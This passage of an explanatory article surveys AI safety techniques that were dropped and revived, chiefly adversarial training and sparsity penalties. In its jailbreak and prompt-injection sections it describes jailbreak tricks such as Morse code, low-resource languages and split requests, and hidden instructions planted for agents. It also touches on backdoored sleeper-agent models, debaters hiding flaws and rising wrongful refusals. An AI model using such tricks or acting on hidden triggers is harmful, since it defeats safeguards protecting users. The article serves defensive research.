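# AI safety techniques that were dropped and later revived

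## What does it mean for a safety technique to be dropped and revived?

AI safety techniques are methods for making machine learning systems less likely to cause harm, whether because of a malicious user, an error or a system pursuing something its developers never wanted. Researchers have dropped many of these methods, often after someone found a flaw, and later revived some of them. Five revived methods are prominent enough to examine in detail: adversarial training, sparsity penalties, debate, classifier guards and ensembling.

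Neural networks, which underlie today's leading AI systems, were also dropped and later revived. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) describes the history of AI research as one of "promise, failure and rehabilitation", and neural networks went through all three stages. Because we know how their case turned out, it is a good one for working out what "dropped" and "revived" mean.

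### How a network learns

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. In an image network, the early layers may respond to edges and the deeper ones to patterns such as faces, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These features emerge in training and are not written by hand.

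Training needs a loss function, a formula that turns the gap between the network's output and the right answer into a single number, where lower is better. Take about the smallest possible case: one unit that only multiplies and adds, two inputs both equal to 1, weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and a right answer of 0. The output is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If the loss is the squared error, it comes to 0.8² = 0.64. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, here 2 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.6, so raising either weight would make the loss worse. The training algorithm moves each weight a little the other way:

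new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.34 and 0.14, the output falls to 0.48 and the loss falls to about 0.23. The algorithm then repeats the step, usually with other examples. In a network of many layers, the slope for an early weight depends on all the later calculations that the weight affects. Backpropagation, an algorithm that works from the last layer back to the first, computes all the slopes without repeating calculations. Developers train large language models the same way at enormous scale, first to predict text and later to produce answers that human raters prefer.

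Adversarial training changes the examples in this loop: developers search for inputs that make the model fail, then train on those. A sparsity penalty changes the loss, which becomes something like

loss = error + λ × (sum of the sizes of the activations)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Training then pushes most activations to zero. (The same trick works on weights.) Debate changes where the training signal comes from, because two AI systems argue before a weaker judge and the judge's verdict stands in for the right answer. Ensembling and classifier guards can leave the model's weights alone. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models or detectors into one decision, and a classifier guard is a separate model or probe that checks what goes into or comes out of a system and can block it.

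### Classifiers, errors and attackers

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, usually by giving each input a score and comparing the score with a threshold. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder, but with a threshold of 0.95, only the first does. A legitimate email in the spam folder is a false positive, and a spam message in the inbox is a false negative. Raising the threshold tends to keep more legitimate mail out of the spam folder but also to let more spam into the inbox.

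The trade-off is worse when the target is rare. Suppose that only 0.01% of emails are spam, a figure Google uses to show why 0.5 can be a bad threshold. A million emails then contain 100 spam messages. A filter that caught all 100 but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 9,999 legitimate emails, so about 99 in every 100 flagged messages would be legitimate. A guard on a chatbot has the same problem if few users want anything dangerous.

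Attackers also try to defeat the guard. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of writing the request in Morse code, translating it into a language that is scarce in the training data, such as Swahili, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions across separate conversations. Many current models resist most of these tricks, but attackers keep finding new ones. An attacker may spend a week looking for a single false negative, so an error rate measured on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to performance under attack, and much of the scepticism about safety techniques starts from this problem.

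### Four ways of being dropped

A technique has been dropped when the people who pursued it no longer treat it as a main line of work, whether or not anyone has shown that it fails.

Researchers may show that the technique does not work, but even a proof of this has limits. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert stressed that perceptrons, an early type of neural network with a single trainable layer, cannot compute "exclusive-or", a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The result still holds, but it did not apply to networks with several trainable layers, which turned out to be the ones that mattered. American interest in neural networks of all kinds fell anyway.

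A team may instead give a technique lower priority while still thinking it has some use. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few active features. Outsiders can easily mistake such a decision about how one group spends its time for a judgment of the method.

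Sometimes a technique is dropped just because the people working on it move on. *Appendices to the live agendas*, a set of lists that covers alignment work up to 2023, includes a "graveyard" of research programmes that seem to be dead. One entry covers a project on AI assistants for alignment research at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group. According to the entry, such assistants are still an active topic, but EleutherAI does not seem to be working on them. A project can end this way without anyone refuting its ideas, and a later reader may find no document that explains why it stopped.

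Other work can absorb a technique and rename it. The same graveyard has the line "Debate is now called Critiques and ERO", where ERO stands for externalised reasoning oversight, which means checking the reasoning a model writes out. Impact measures, which penalise an AI system for changing its surroundings more than its task requires, have an arrow pointing to "power aversion". How much of the original technique survives is a matter of judgement. Critiques, for example, keep the part of debate in which one model points out another's mistakes, but they don't need the back-and-forth before a judge.

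Several entries in the graveyard end in a question mark, and that uncertainty seems appropriate. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, the main post from which the lists were cut, describes a field with "nearly no ratchet" and no common knowledge of what researchers have abandoned or renamed, or why. Any history of dropped techniques has to work without that common knowledge.

### Four ways of coming back

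A technique can return largely unchanged because the conditions around it have changed. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that this happened to deep neural networks. Most of the algorithmic parts were decades old. Hooker dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988, and its pairing with deep convolutional networks (a design for images) to 1989. The general-purpose processors of the time were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications these networks need, because data had to pass one piece at a time through a single channel between processor and memory. Graphics chips run many simple multiplications in parallel, and in the 2000s researchers began using them for neural networks. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to classify cats. A paper published a year later described solving the same task with two such cores and four graphics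 chips.

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to know how a losing idea would have done on different machines. That caveat applies to dropped safety techniques too. There is rarely a way to check the tempting claim that a neglected method's time has not yet come.

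Researchers can also repair a technique by changing its rules, as they did with debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the technique and supported it with argument, theory and only a basic experiment on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) identified a weakness in the theory, which assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. For a problem of size 50, that could mean 2⁵⁰ steps, which is more than a quadrillion. The new protocols let the honest debater succeed with a polynomial number of steps, such as 50², or 2,500, even against a dishonest debater that may use exponentially many.

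A technique can also return as one part of a combination. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that combine a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. These systems follow the principle of defence in depth, layering imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives a similar rationale for putting classifiers and monitors around a model that may have vulnerabilities. The old objection can still be true, because the technique is no longer expected to work alone. Adversarial training may make jailbreaks rarer even if it cannot prevent them all, and a filter can catch some of the rest. How much the combination helps depends on whether the layers fail under the same conditions, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) treats as a crucial question for the field.

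Finally, someone may reinvent a technique without reference to the original. David Rumelhart worked out backpropagation around 1982 unaware of the earlier versions, and so did not cite them. A possible example in safety research is the KL penalty, which keeps a language model close to its starting behaviour during later training and does roughly what an older proposal, the quantiliser, was meant to do. People who reinvent a method don't know the old objections to it. This can help if the objections were bad, but good ones have to be discovered again.

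### Who dropped it, and had the reason gone?

The same three questions apply to every case that follows: who dropped the technique, what reason they gave, and whether that reason had gone away by the time the technique came back.

The answers are fairly clear for neural networks. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* records that computer scientists had largely abandoned them by the end of the 1960s in favour of symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. The reasons were limited computing power and, after 1969, the inability of single-layer networks to compute exclusive-or. By the time of the revival, backpropagation could train networks with several layers, which can compute exclusive-or, and graphics chips supplied the computing power.

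Safety techniques are seldom such clear cases. The reason for dropping a technique may still hold even though the technique is now used for a more modest task, as adversarial training is within a layered defence. This kind of revival is respectable if its supporters make only the more modest claim. A revival is more worrying when the reason still holds and nobody mentions it.

An account of a dropped technique should specify who dropped it, because often one community abandons a technique while another continues to work on it. Neural network research, for example, continued in the Soviet Union and Japan during years when it was supposedly dead. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published a method for training deep networks in the Soviet Union in 1965, and a network with eight layers followed in 1971. In Japan, Shun'ichi Amari published work on training a multilayer network in 1967, and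 Kunihiko Fukushima introduced a forerunner of modern image networks in 1979.

Debate repeats the pattern on a smaller scale. In December 2020 a post on the AI Alignment Forum described the "obfuscated arguments" problem, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument so large that nobody, including the honest opponent, can find the flaw in it. By 2023 debate was on the graveyard list, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues published their repair in November of that year. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, then outlined a safety case around the method, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026) added further theory, and by September 2026 the Australian AI Safety Institute had partnered on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

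The table gives the outline for each of the five techniques.

| Technique | First proposal | Main objection | Low point | Form of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2013–14, for image classifiers | Protects mainly against attacks like those in training | New jailbreaks kept appearing after each round of training | Combination: one layer beside filters and monitors |
| Sparsity penalties | 1990s, in statistics and models of vision | The few features kept may leave out what a task needs | Google DeepMind's team lowered SAE research in priority | Repaired variants, and use as one tool among several |
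| Debate | 2018, by Irving and colleagues | A dishonest debater can hide a flaw in a huge argument | 2020–23, from the obfuscated arguments problem to the graveyard | Repair: new protocols from 2023 |
| Classifier guards | 1990s, as spam filters | Attackers evade them, and false positives block harmless use | Late 2010s, when attackers evaded detectors of manipulated images | Combination: filters on a chatbot's inputs and outputs |
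| Ensembling | Around 1990, for neural networks | The members may all fail on the same input | Late 2010s, when attackers beat several weak defences joined together | Combination of unlike safeguards, as defence in depth |

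## Why did adversarial training lose credit, and in what form did it return?

Adversarial training began as a remedy for a weakness of image classifiers. In 2013 researchers discovered that they could make a network misclassify a picture it had previously got right by changing the picture too slightly for anyone to notice. The natural response was to generate many of these "adversarial examples" and train networks on them with the correct labels.

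Early versions of adversarial training mostly protected a network against the attack that had generated its training examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues began by defining what a robust network should achieve, which is a low loss on every altered version of an image that an attacker could make within some limit.

### One training step

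In symbols, the objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label, L the loss, δ the change to the image, and S the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, S usually contains every δ that changes no pixel value by more than a small amount ε, such as 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Training on this objective lowers the average loss on the worst permitted version of each image, rather than on the unchanged images used in ordinary training. If that loss gets close to zero, no permitted change can fool the network, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

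Each training step begins with an inner search, which holds the weights fixed and looks for the δ that raises the loss most. The search computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than ε. After several rounds, the outer update adjusts the weights as usual, with the altered image as the training example.

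The one-unit network from the previous section can show both the inner search and the outer update. Its inputs are both 1, its weights are 0.5 and 0.3, and the right answer is 0, so the output is 0.8 and the loss is 0.64. The attacker may move each input by up to 0.1. The slopes of the loss with respect to the inputs are 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 and 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.48. Both are positive, so the inner search raises both inputs to 1.1. This increases the output to 0.88 and the loss to about 0.77. For the outer update, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is 2 × 0.88 × 1.1, or about 1.94. With a step size of 0.1, the weights fall to about 0.31 and 0.11, and the loss on the altered inputs falls to about 0.21.

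In a real network, nobody can be sure that the inner search has found the worst change, because the loss has many peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached were all about the same height. They conjectured that any attacker who also follows the slope of the loss would do little better. The experiments are decent evidence for this conjecture but don't prove it, and the promise of safety against every permitted change depends on it.

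The network did well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, still classifying 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack tested. It did much worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck". It scored 87.3% on unaltered pictures and 45.8% under attack, a result the team called "still far from satisfactory".

### What robustness cost in image models

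The most obvious drawback was the extra computation, since every weight update needs a search first. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated that a training iteration with the usual ten-step search takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robust networks also need to be bigger. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, they ended up with networks that gave every image the same label. Robust networks need more data too. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, for a task whose original training set has 50,000. Researchers often shorten the search for larger images. *Generalist++* (2025), for example, cut it from ten steps to three for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

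Robust networks also did worse on ordinary images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without the inner search. At ε = 8, the inner search raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.93% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.20% to 79.57%. Mixing unaltered images into the training recovered some of the lost accuracy but reduced robustness by a roughly similar amount.

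They also proved that for some data the trade-off is unavoidable. In their example, each input has one strong feature, which points to the right label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each of which is almost pure noise with a slight lean towards the right label. Say there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average lean of 0.03 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them shrinks the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the average points to the right label more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06, which is tiny compared with the noise in that feature, can change the average lean from 0.03 to −0.03, so the classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time.

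The theorem makes this general for data of this sort. If the strong feature is right with probability p, any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ (δ is now just an error rate) has accuracy under attack of at most

p / (1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack. More data doesn't help, because the tradeoff comes from how the data is distributed, not from how the classifier is trained. The theorem doesn't show that photographs of cats and dogs have this structure, though the CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with it.

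The most important drawback for safety is that the objective covers only changes in S. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply once the changes became a little larger than those in training. Training with a quick one-step search sometimes produced networks with no resistance to a multi-step search, even within the same ε. Protection sometimes carried over to other types of change, but not reliably. The MNIST network also withstood fairly large changes of a type it had not met in training, where the limit applied to the total size of the change and not to each pixel. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard under three ways of measuring the size of a change, and found worst-case failures that testing with only the standard measure misses. Real attackers also have no reason to stay within any of these limits, since someone who wants to fool a content filter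 can send a different picture.

### Image robustness today

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard, with ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scores 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% on unaltered images for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, with ε halved to 4, the most robust model scores 62.12% under attack and 78.80% on unaltered images, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model. Part of the gap on unaltered images is due to robustness researchers using older network designs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design, the adversarially trained models lost an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the benchmark.

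Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, which most people would consider a toy problem, has risen from about 46% to about 75% since 2017. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to estimate how much further the same approach could go. The curves level off near 90%, and getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. People who were shown some of the attacked pictures also got only about 90% right, because about a tenth of the pictures no longer looked like the labeled object. The realistic ceiling is therefore about 90% rather than 100%, which makes today's scores look somewhat better.

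The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Researchers may have moved on, or may just not have submitted anything. Work on image robustness continues. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 from a network with built-in randomness and no adversarial training, but randomised networks are tested differently from those on the leaderboard, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Tsipras and colleagues had raised hopes of a side benefit by finding that robust networks rely on features closer to the ones people see, but according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a robust network need not sort images the way people do.

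### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Safety researchers instead wanted to know whether adversarial training could remove rare, disastrous failures that nobody can define with a formula. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) reviews the best-known attempt.

Redwood, an AI safety organisation, chose an artificial task in which injury stood in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and the system was never to produce a sentence in which anybody got hurt. A classifier estimated the probability that each proposed sentence described an injury, and the system discarded any that scored above a very strict threshold. The team wanted a filter that, as far as it could tell, never let an injury through. It believed this would have been the first time a deep learning system had avoided a hard-to-define catastrophe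 so reliably.

Attackers in this project could write whatever they liked, with no bound ε on their changes. Contractors composed story openings and continuations that described an injury but still got a low score from the classifier. They worked unaided at first and later had a rewriting tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements. The team also added automatic paraphrases, and trained new versions of the classifier on the failures found in these ways.

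The first results, reported in May 2022, seemed successful. About 2.5% of the continuations in the original stories contained an injury, compared with about 0.003% when the filter was used, even before any adversarial training. Finding one failure by random sampling would have required labelling about 30,000 examples, at a cost of about $10,000, whereas a contractor with the tool could find one in 13 minutes, for about $8. After the filter was trained on several thousand adversarial examples, the same search took 26 minutes. The filter rejected more than half of all proposed sentences but hardly affected quality; raters preferred the unfiltered sentences only about 51% of the time.

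Adversarial training contributed little to these figures. Ordinary training and the strict threshold account for the whole fall from 2.5% to 0.003%. Adversarial training then lowered the estimate to 0.002%, a difference of about one failure in a test set of 100,000 examples. The doubled search time was a real gain, but 26 minutes is not much of an obstacle to a determined attacker.

By September the team had come to the same view and said it regretted the tone of the first report. One member had needed only about 40 minutes with the tool to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave this a 0.10% probability of containing an injury. The classifier failed even on examples like those it had been trained on. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it passed more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples as harmless, although people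 had labelled 79% of the corresponding training examples as injurious.

Even so, Redwood Research declined to call this a demonstrated negative result, because its own choices could explain the failure. The team had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a vague reference to a throat slit the day before. The training data contained hardly any blatant cases, so it was unsurprising that those survived. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final version of the tool. Contractors could therefore reuse the same few tricks, and the classifier may have learned only to recognize patterns the tool left in the text. Finally, a small model could fail at this task simply by not understanding that a passage described an injury, whereas the team worries most about failures in which a system does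 harm because it is capable enough to do so.

The team concluded that nobody should expect robustness to come easily, and that the project gave little evidence about what a better-run attempt would achieve. That seems fair, although one could excuse almost any failed first attempt the same way. The team remained enthusiastic about adversarial training but moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check, partly because fixing the injury project would have meant starting nearly from scratch.

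### Alex Ray's objections

Alex Ray, a machine learning researcher, was more sceptical, partly because of past research. Ray recalled whole rooms of conference posters on tiny changes to images. Nearly all of them claimed to help with AI safety or alignment, and Ray thought almost all of those claims were wrong.

Ray also objected to the method itself. Adversarial training mostly makes a model more capable, because it removes errors that the developers can already see. The errors they can't see remain, and those are the ones that matter for alignment. The method is also expensive, so a developer who uses it may fall behind one who doesn't. And training against one kind of attack gives poor protection against others. Ray's explanation, labelled as a wild conjecture, was that each round of training may remove some adversarial examples and create new ones of a different kind.

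The objection about narrow protection is well supported by the image results. The conjecture that each round merely swaps old failures for new ones is weaker. Redwood's later classifiers resisted most of the examples written against the earlier ones, while the earlier classifiers failed on most of the examples written against the later ones. If the conjecture were right, the earlier classifiers should have done better, though this was only one small project. Ray conceded that a strong enough attacker and a wide enough range of attacks might eventually produce a robust model, and considered adversarial training useful as one of many tools, but not a good path to aligned AI.

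*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper led by researchers at Anthropic, raised another concern, that adversarial training can hide misbehaviour instead of removing it. If a model misbehaves only when a hidden trigger appears, the training can teach it to respond to that trigger more precisely.

### Searching activations instead of text

Redwood's retrospective listed several open questions, including whether a simple form of "relaxed" adversarial training might work, meaning one in which the attacker need not produce an actual input. Latent adversarial training (LAT) fits that description. The attacker alters the activations partway through the network and leaves the text alone. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the objective in a form close to this:

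min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ L(f(x), y) + λ × max over H′ near H(x) of L(f(x; H′), y) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the text x. In the second, H(x) is the activations at a chosen layer, and H′ is an altered version within a set distance of H(x). The network runs normally up to that layer, then continues from H′ instead of H(x) to produce the output f(x; H′). The number λ sets how much the attacked version counts.

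This means the inner search takes much less compute. Text comes in separate words or pieces of words, and a word can't be moved 1% of the way towards another, so an attacker who searches text has to try many substitutions and run the model on them. Activations are numbers, so the search can follow the slope directly, as it does with pixels. He and his colleagues compared the two methods on language models adapted to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a method that searches text needed about 3,750 trillion operations per training step, and LAT needed 167 trillion. LAT also protected the model better. An attack that adds an optimised string to the end of the review succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 58% after training on text attacks and 2% after LAT. The gap in protection was much narrower for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, at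 19% against 14%, and the text-based method might have improved with more rounds.

The search is also broader in principle. A text attack tests one prompt at a time, while a single change to the activations may resemble the effect of many different prompts, including ones nobody has thought of. But the search can also reach internal states that no text would produce, so some of the training may go towards stopping impossible attacks.

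### What latent training achieves in chatbots

For a chatbot, the inner search usually looks for a change in the activations that makes the model more likely to answer a harmful request. The outer update then trains the model to refuse despite that change, while another term in the loss keeps its answers to harmless requests close to what they were. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions on three open models. The table gives results for the original models, standard LAT, which aims at a fixed harmful answer, and the paper's own version. An automatic grader scored the attacks by how much harmful help the answers contain, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

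| Model | Training | Optimised-text attack | Code-style attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 49.94 | 23.34 | 5.58% |
| | Standard LAT | 6.90 | 19.87 | 21.51% |
| | Chen and colleagues | 1.32 | 6.33 | 12.48% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 29.79 | 22.34 | 9.97% |
| | Standard LAT | 4.54 | 19.24 | 38.44% |
| | Chen and colleagues | 2.15 | 8.32 | 19.52% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 63.34 | 25.87 | 1.21% |
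| | Standard LAT | 9.73 | 22.81 | 4.67% |
| | Chen and colleagues | 3.15 | 8.88 | 4.15% |

Standard LAT works very well against the optimised-text attack but hardly at all against the attack that disguises a request as a programming task, so the old problem of narrow protection remains. Chen and colleagues trace this to the inner search, which keeps finding much the same failure, a model that simply complies. Their version searches for many changes at once and rewards the search when those changes push the model in different directions. Some of the changes it found led to role-play, others to code or to answers in other languages. In a follow-up test on Qwen, the 64 most varied changes protected the model as well as the full set of 512, so variety seems to matter more than quantity. That supports Ray's concession about a wide enough range of attacks. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge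 that every current version of LAT adds something to the activations, and so explores only states near those the model already reaches.

The loss of ordinary accuracy has also returned, now as wrongful refusals. Standard LAT raised Llama's rate of wrongful refusals from 9.97% to 38.44%. Two variants from 2025, ReFAT and Deep-Refusal, were only slightly better, at 29.87% and 32.33%, and even Chen and colleagues' version roughly doubled the original rate. The test consists entirely of borderline requests, so the rate in everyday use would be far lower. General ability fell less. Qwen's average on standard academic tests dropped from 79.4 to 75.1 with standard LAT and to 76.8 with Chen and colleagues' version.

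Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, found a similar trade-off when they compared LAT with a defence that adjusts a few of a model's internal features while it runs. On three of four models, LAT reached a higher peak level of safety. On the fourth, a Llama model, the two were about equally safe, but LAT reduced the model's usefulness markedly more. LAT also fixes the balance between safety and usefulness during training, whereas the operator of the other defence can change it at any time. The comparison slightly favours LAT, which had about twice as much training data.

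LAT takes less computation than searching text, but it still takes a lot. He et al. estimate that an eight-step inner search accounts for about two-thirds of the total. They reduced the total by 29.6% on average by running the search on a trimmed copy of the model and training only a tiny add-on to the original. But on the 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the optimised-text attack's success rate to 15%, from 2% with full LAT.

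### Training against hidden instructions

The large AI companies also use adversarial training on their products, especially against indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or document in the hope that an AI agent will obey them. The companies use AI to search for attacks made of actual text.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind described using an automated attacker to continually generate hidden instructions aimed at Gemini, then training Gemini on these scenarios to ignore the instructions and carry on with the user's request. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it plants such instructions in simulated web pages during training and rewards Claude for not following them. With this training and other safeguards in place, an attacker that adapted its attempts still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser about 1% of the time, which Anthropic called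 a meaningful risk. A month later, OpenAI described using reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to find weaknesses in the agent in its Atlas browser, then training the agent on whatever the attacker found.

This has the same structure as the scheme of Mądry and colleagues, with an AI attacker as the inner search and the agent's training as the outer update. It also corrects one of the mistakes that Redwood identified, since the attacker can start again on each new version of the model. But nobody can write down the set S any more, so even a perfect score against the attacker would not guarantee that the agent resists other attacks. OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and all three companies combine the training with other safeguards, including classifier guards.

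## Why have sparsity penalties gone in and out of use?

Adversarial training changes a model's behaviour without revealing the algorithms that produce it. Researchers have mostly used sparsity to find those algorithms, in a field called mechanistic interpretability. They hope that when most activations or weights are zero, each of the few that remain will have a meaning people can recognise. Some researchers build sparsity into the model itself, and others train a separate sparse network to analyse it. Both approaches have lost support and regained some of it, for different reasons.

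### Why one neuron responds to many things

The obvious way to read a network is to see what makes each of its units, or neurons, respond. This works for some neurons, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Knowing that such a neuron is active reveals very little about what the network has detected.

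The leading explanation is superposition, the subject of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network can use far more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in Korean") than it has neurons, because each feature has its own pattern of activity across many neurons and these patterns can overlap. This works as long as the features are sparse, meaning only a few are present at once.

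Two neurons and three features are enough to show the idea. Suppose the features produce these activations:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's reading is the sum of the current activations, each multiplied by the matching number in that feature's pattern, with a negative sum counted as zero. If only A is present, the sum is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so B and C read as zero. The same works for B or C alone, so two neurons can hold three features without error. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each read as about 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the patterns cancel out and all three readings are zero. When features rarely occur together, the extra feature is worth these errors. But the first neuron now responds to all three features, so it is confusing to study alone.

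Sparsity could help in two ways. If a network can have only a few active neurons or connections, it has less room for overlapping patterns and may give each feature its own neuron. If the features are sparse anyway, researchers may be able to recover them from the overlapping patterns afterwards.

### SoLU and the features it hid

Anthropic tried the first approach in 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the fixed function that each neuron applies with one that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

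SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with nearly all of the total going to any number much larger than the rest. SoLU multiplies each input by its share, so inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 stay almost unchanged, while inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1 shrink to 0.25 each. This suppresses features spread thinly across many neurons but preserves those that use only one. SoLU therefore serves the same purpose as a sparsity penalty without adding one to the loss.

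On its own, SoLU made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. After the team added an extra LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales a layer's activations to a fixed overall size, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary ones.

To test whether the neurons had become easier to understand, team members spent a minute or two on each of several hundred neurons, without knowing which model each came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. Some neurons were so specific that they responded to the word "die" in only one language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans). In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The team didn't know why the improvement was smaller, but suggested that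 larger models might represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes.

SoLU shrinks a feature that uses many neurons weakly, but the LayerNorm can then enlarge it again, so the rest of the network can still use it. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that SoLU might be making some features clearer by hiding others, and that this might be part of why performance had recovered. They later became more pessimistic about the test, because the evaluators looked only at strong responses, and a neuron that responds strongly to one thing may respond weakly to many others. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) described SoLU as not "the right approach to that specific problem".

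### Why Anthropic turned away from sparse models

Anthropic had expected a model without superposition to perform much worse, but thought it would still be worth having for research. The team changed its mind after finding that removing superposition didn't make the neurons interpretable. Bricken and colleagues report that the team even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Such models can't have overlapping patterns, but their neurons were still polysemantic.

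They explain this with a tiny model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. Four situations, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and each calls for a different next word. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right word. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model is certain about A and must guess among three words the rest of the time:

average loss = ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

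If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has two words to choose between:

average loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

A language model can achieve lower loss when a neuron represents several features ambiguously than when it represents one feature exactly and ignores the rest. Ordinary language-model training will therefore tend to produce polysemantic neurons even where superposition is impossible. Bricken and colleagues concluded that trying to train interpretable models by preventing superposition was "more fundamentally non-viable".

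This is a good argument against sparse activations as a complete solution, but a weaker one against sparse models in general, because it depends on features outnumbering neurons and doesn't cover limits on the connections between neurons. Anthropic remained interested in the general idea, and announced a small working group on more interpretable designs in the same update in which it gave up on SoLU.

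### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers revived the idea of building sparsity into the model in November 2025. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) mainly made the weights sparse instead of the activations. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in a pattern that involves hundreds of other neurons.

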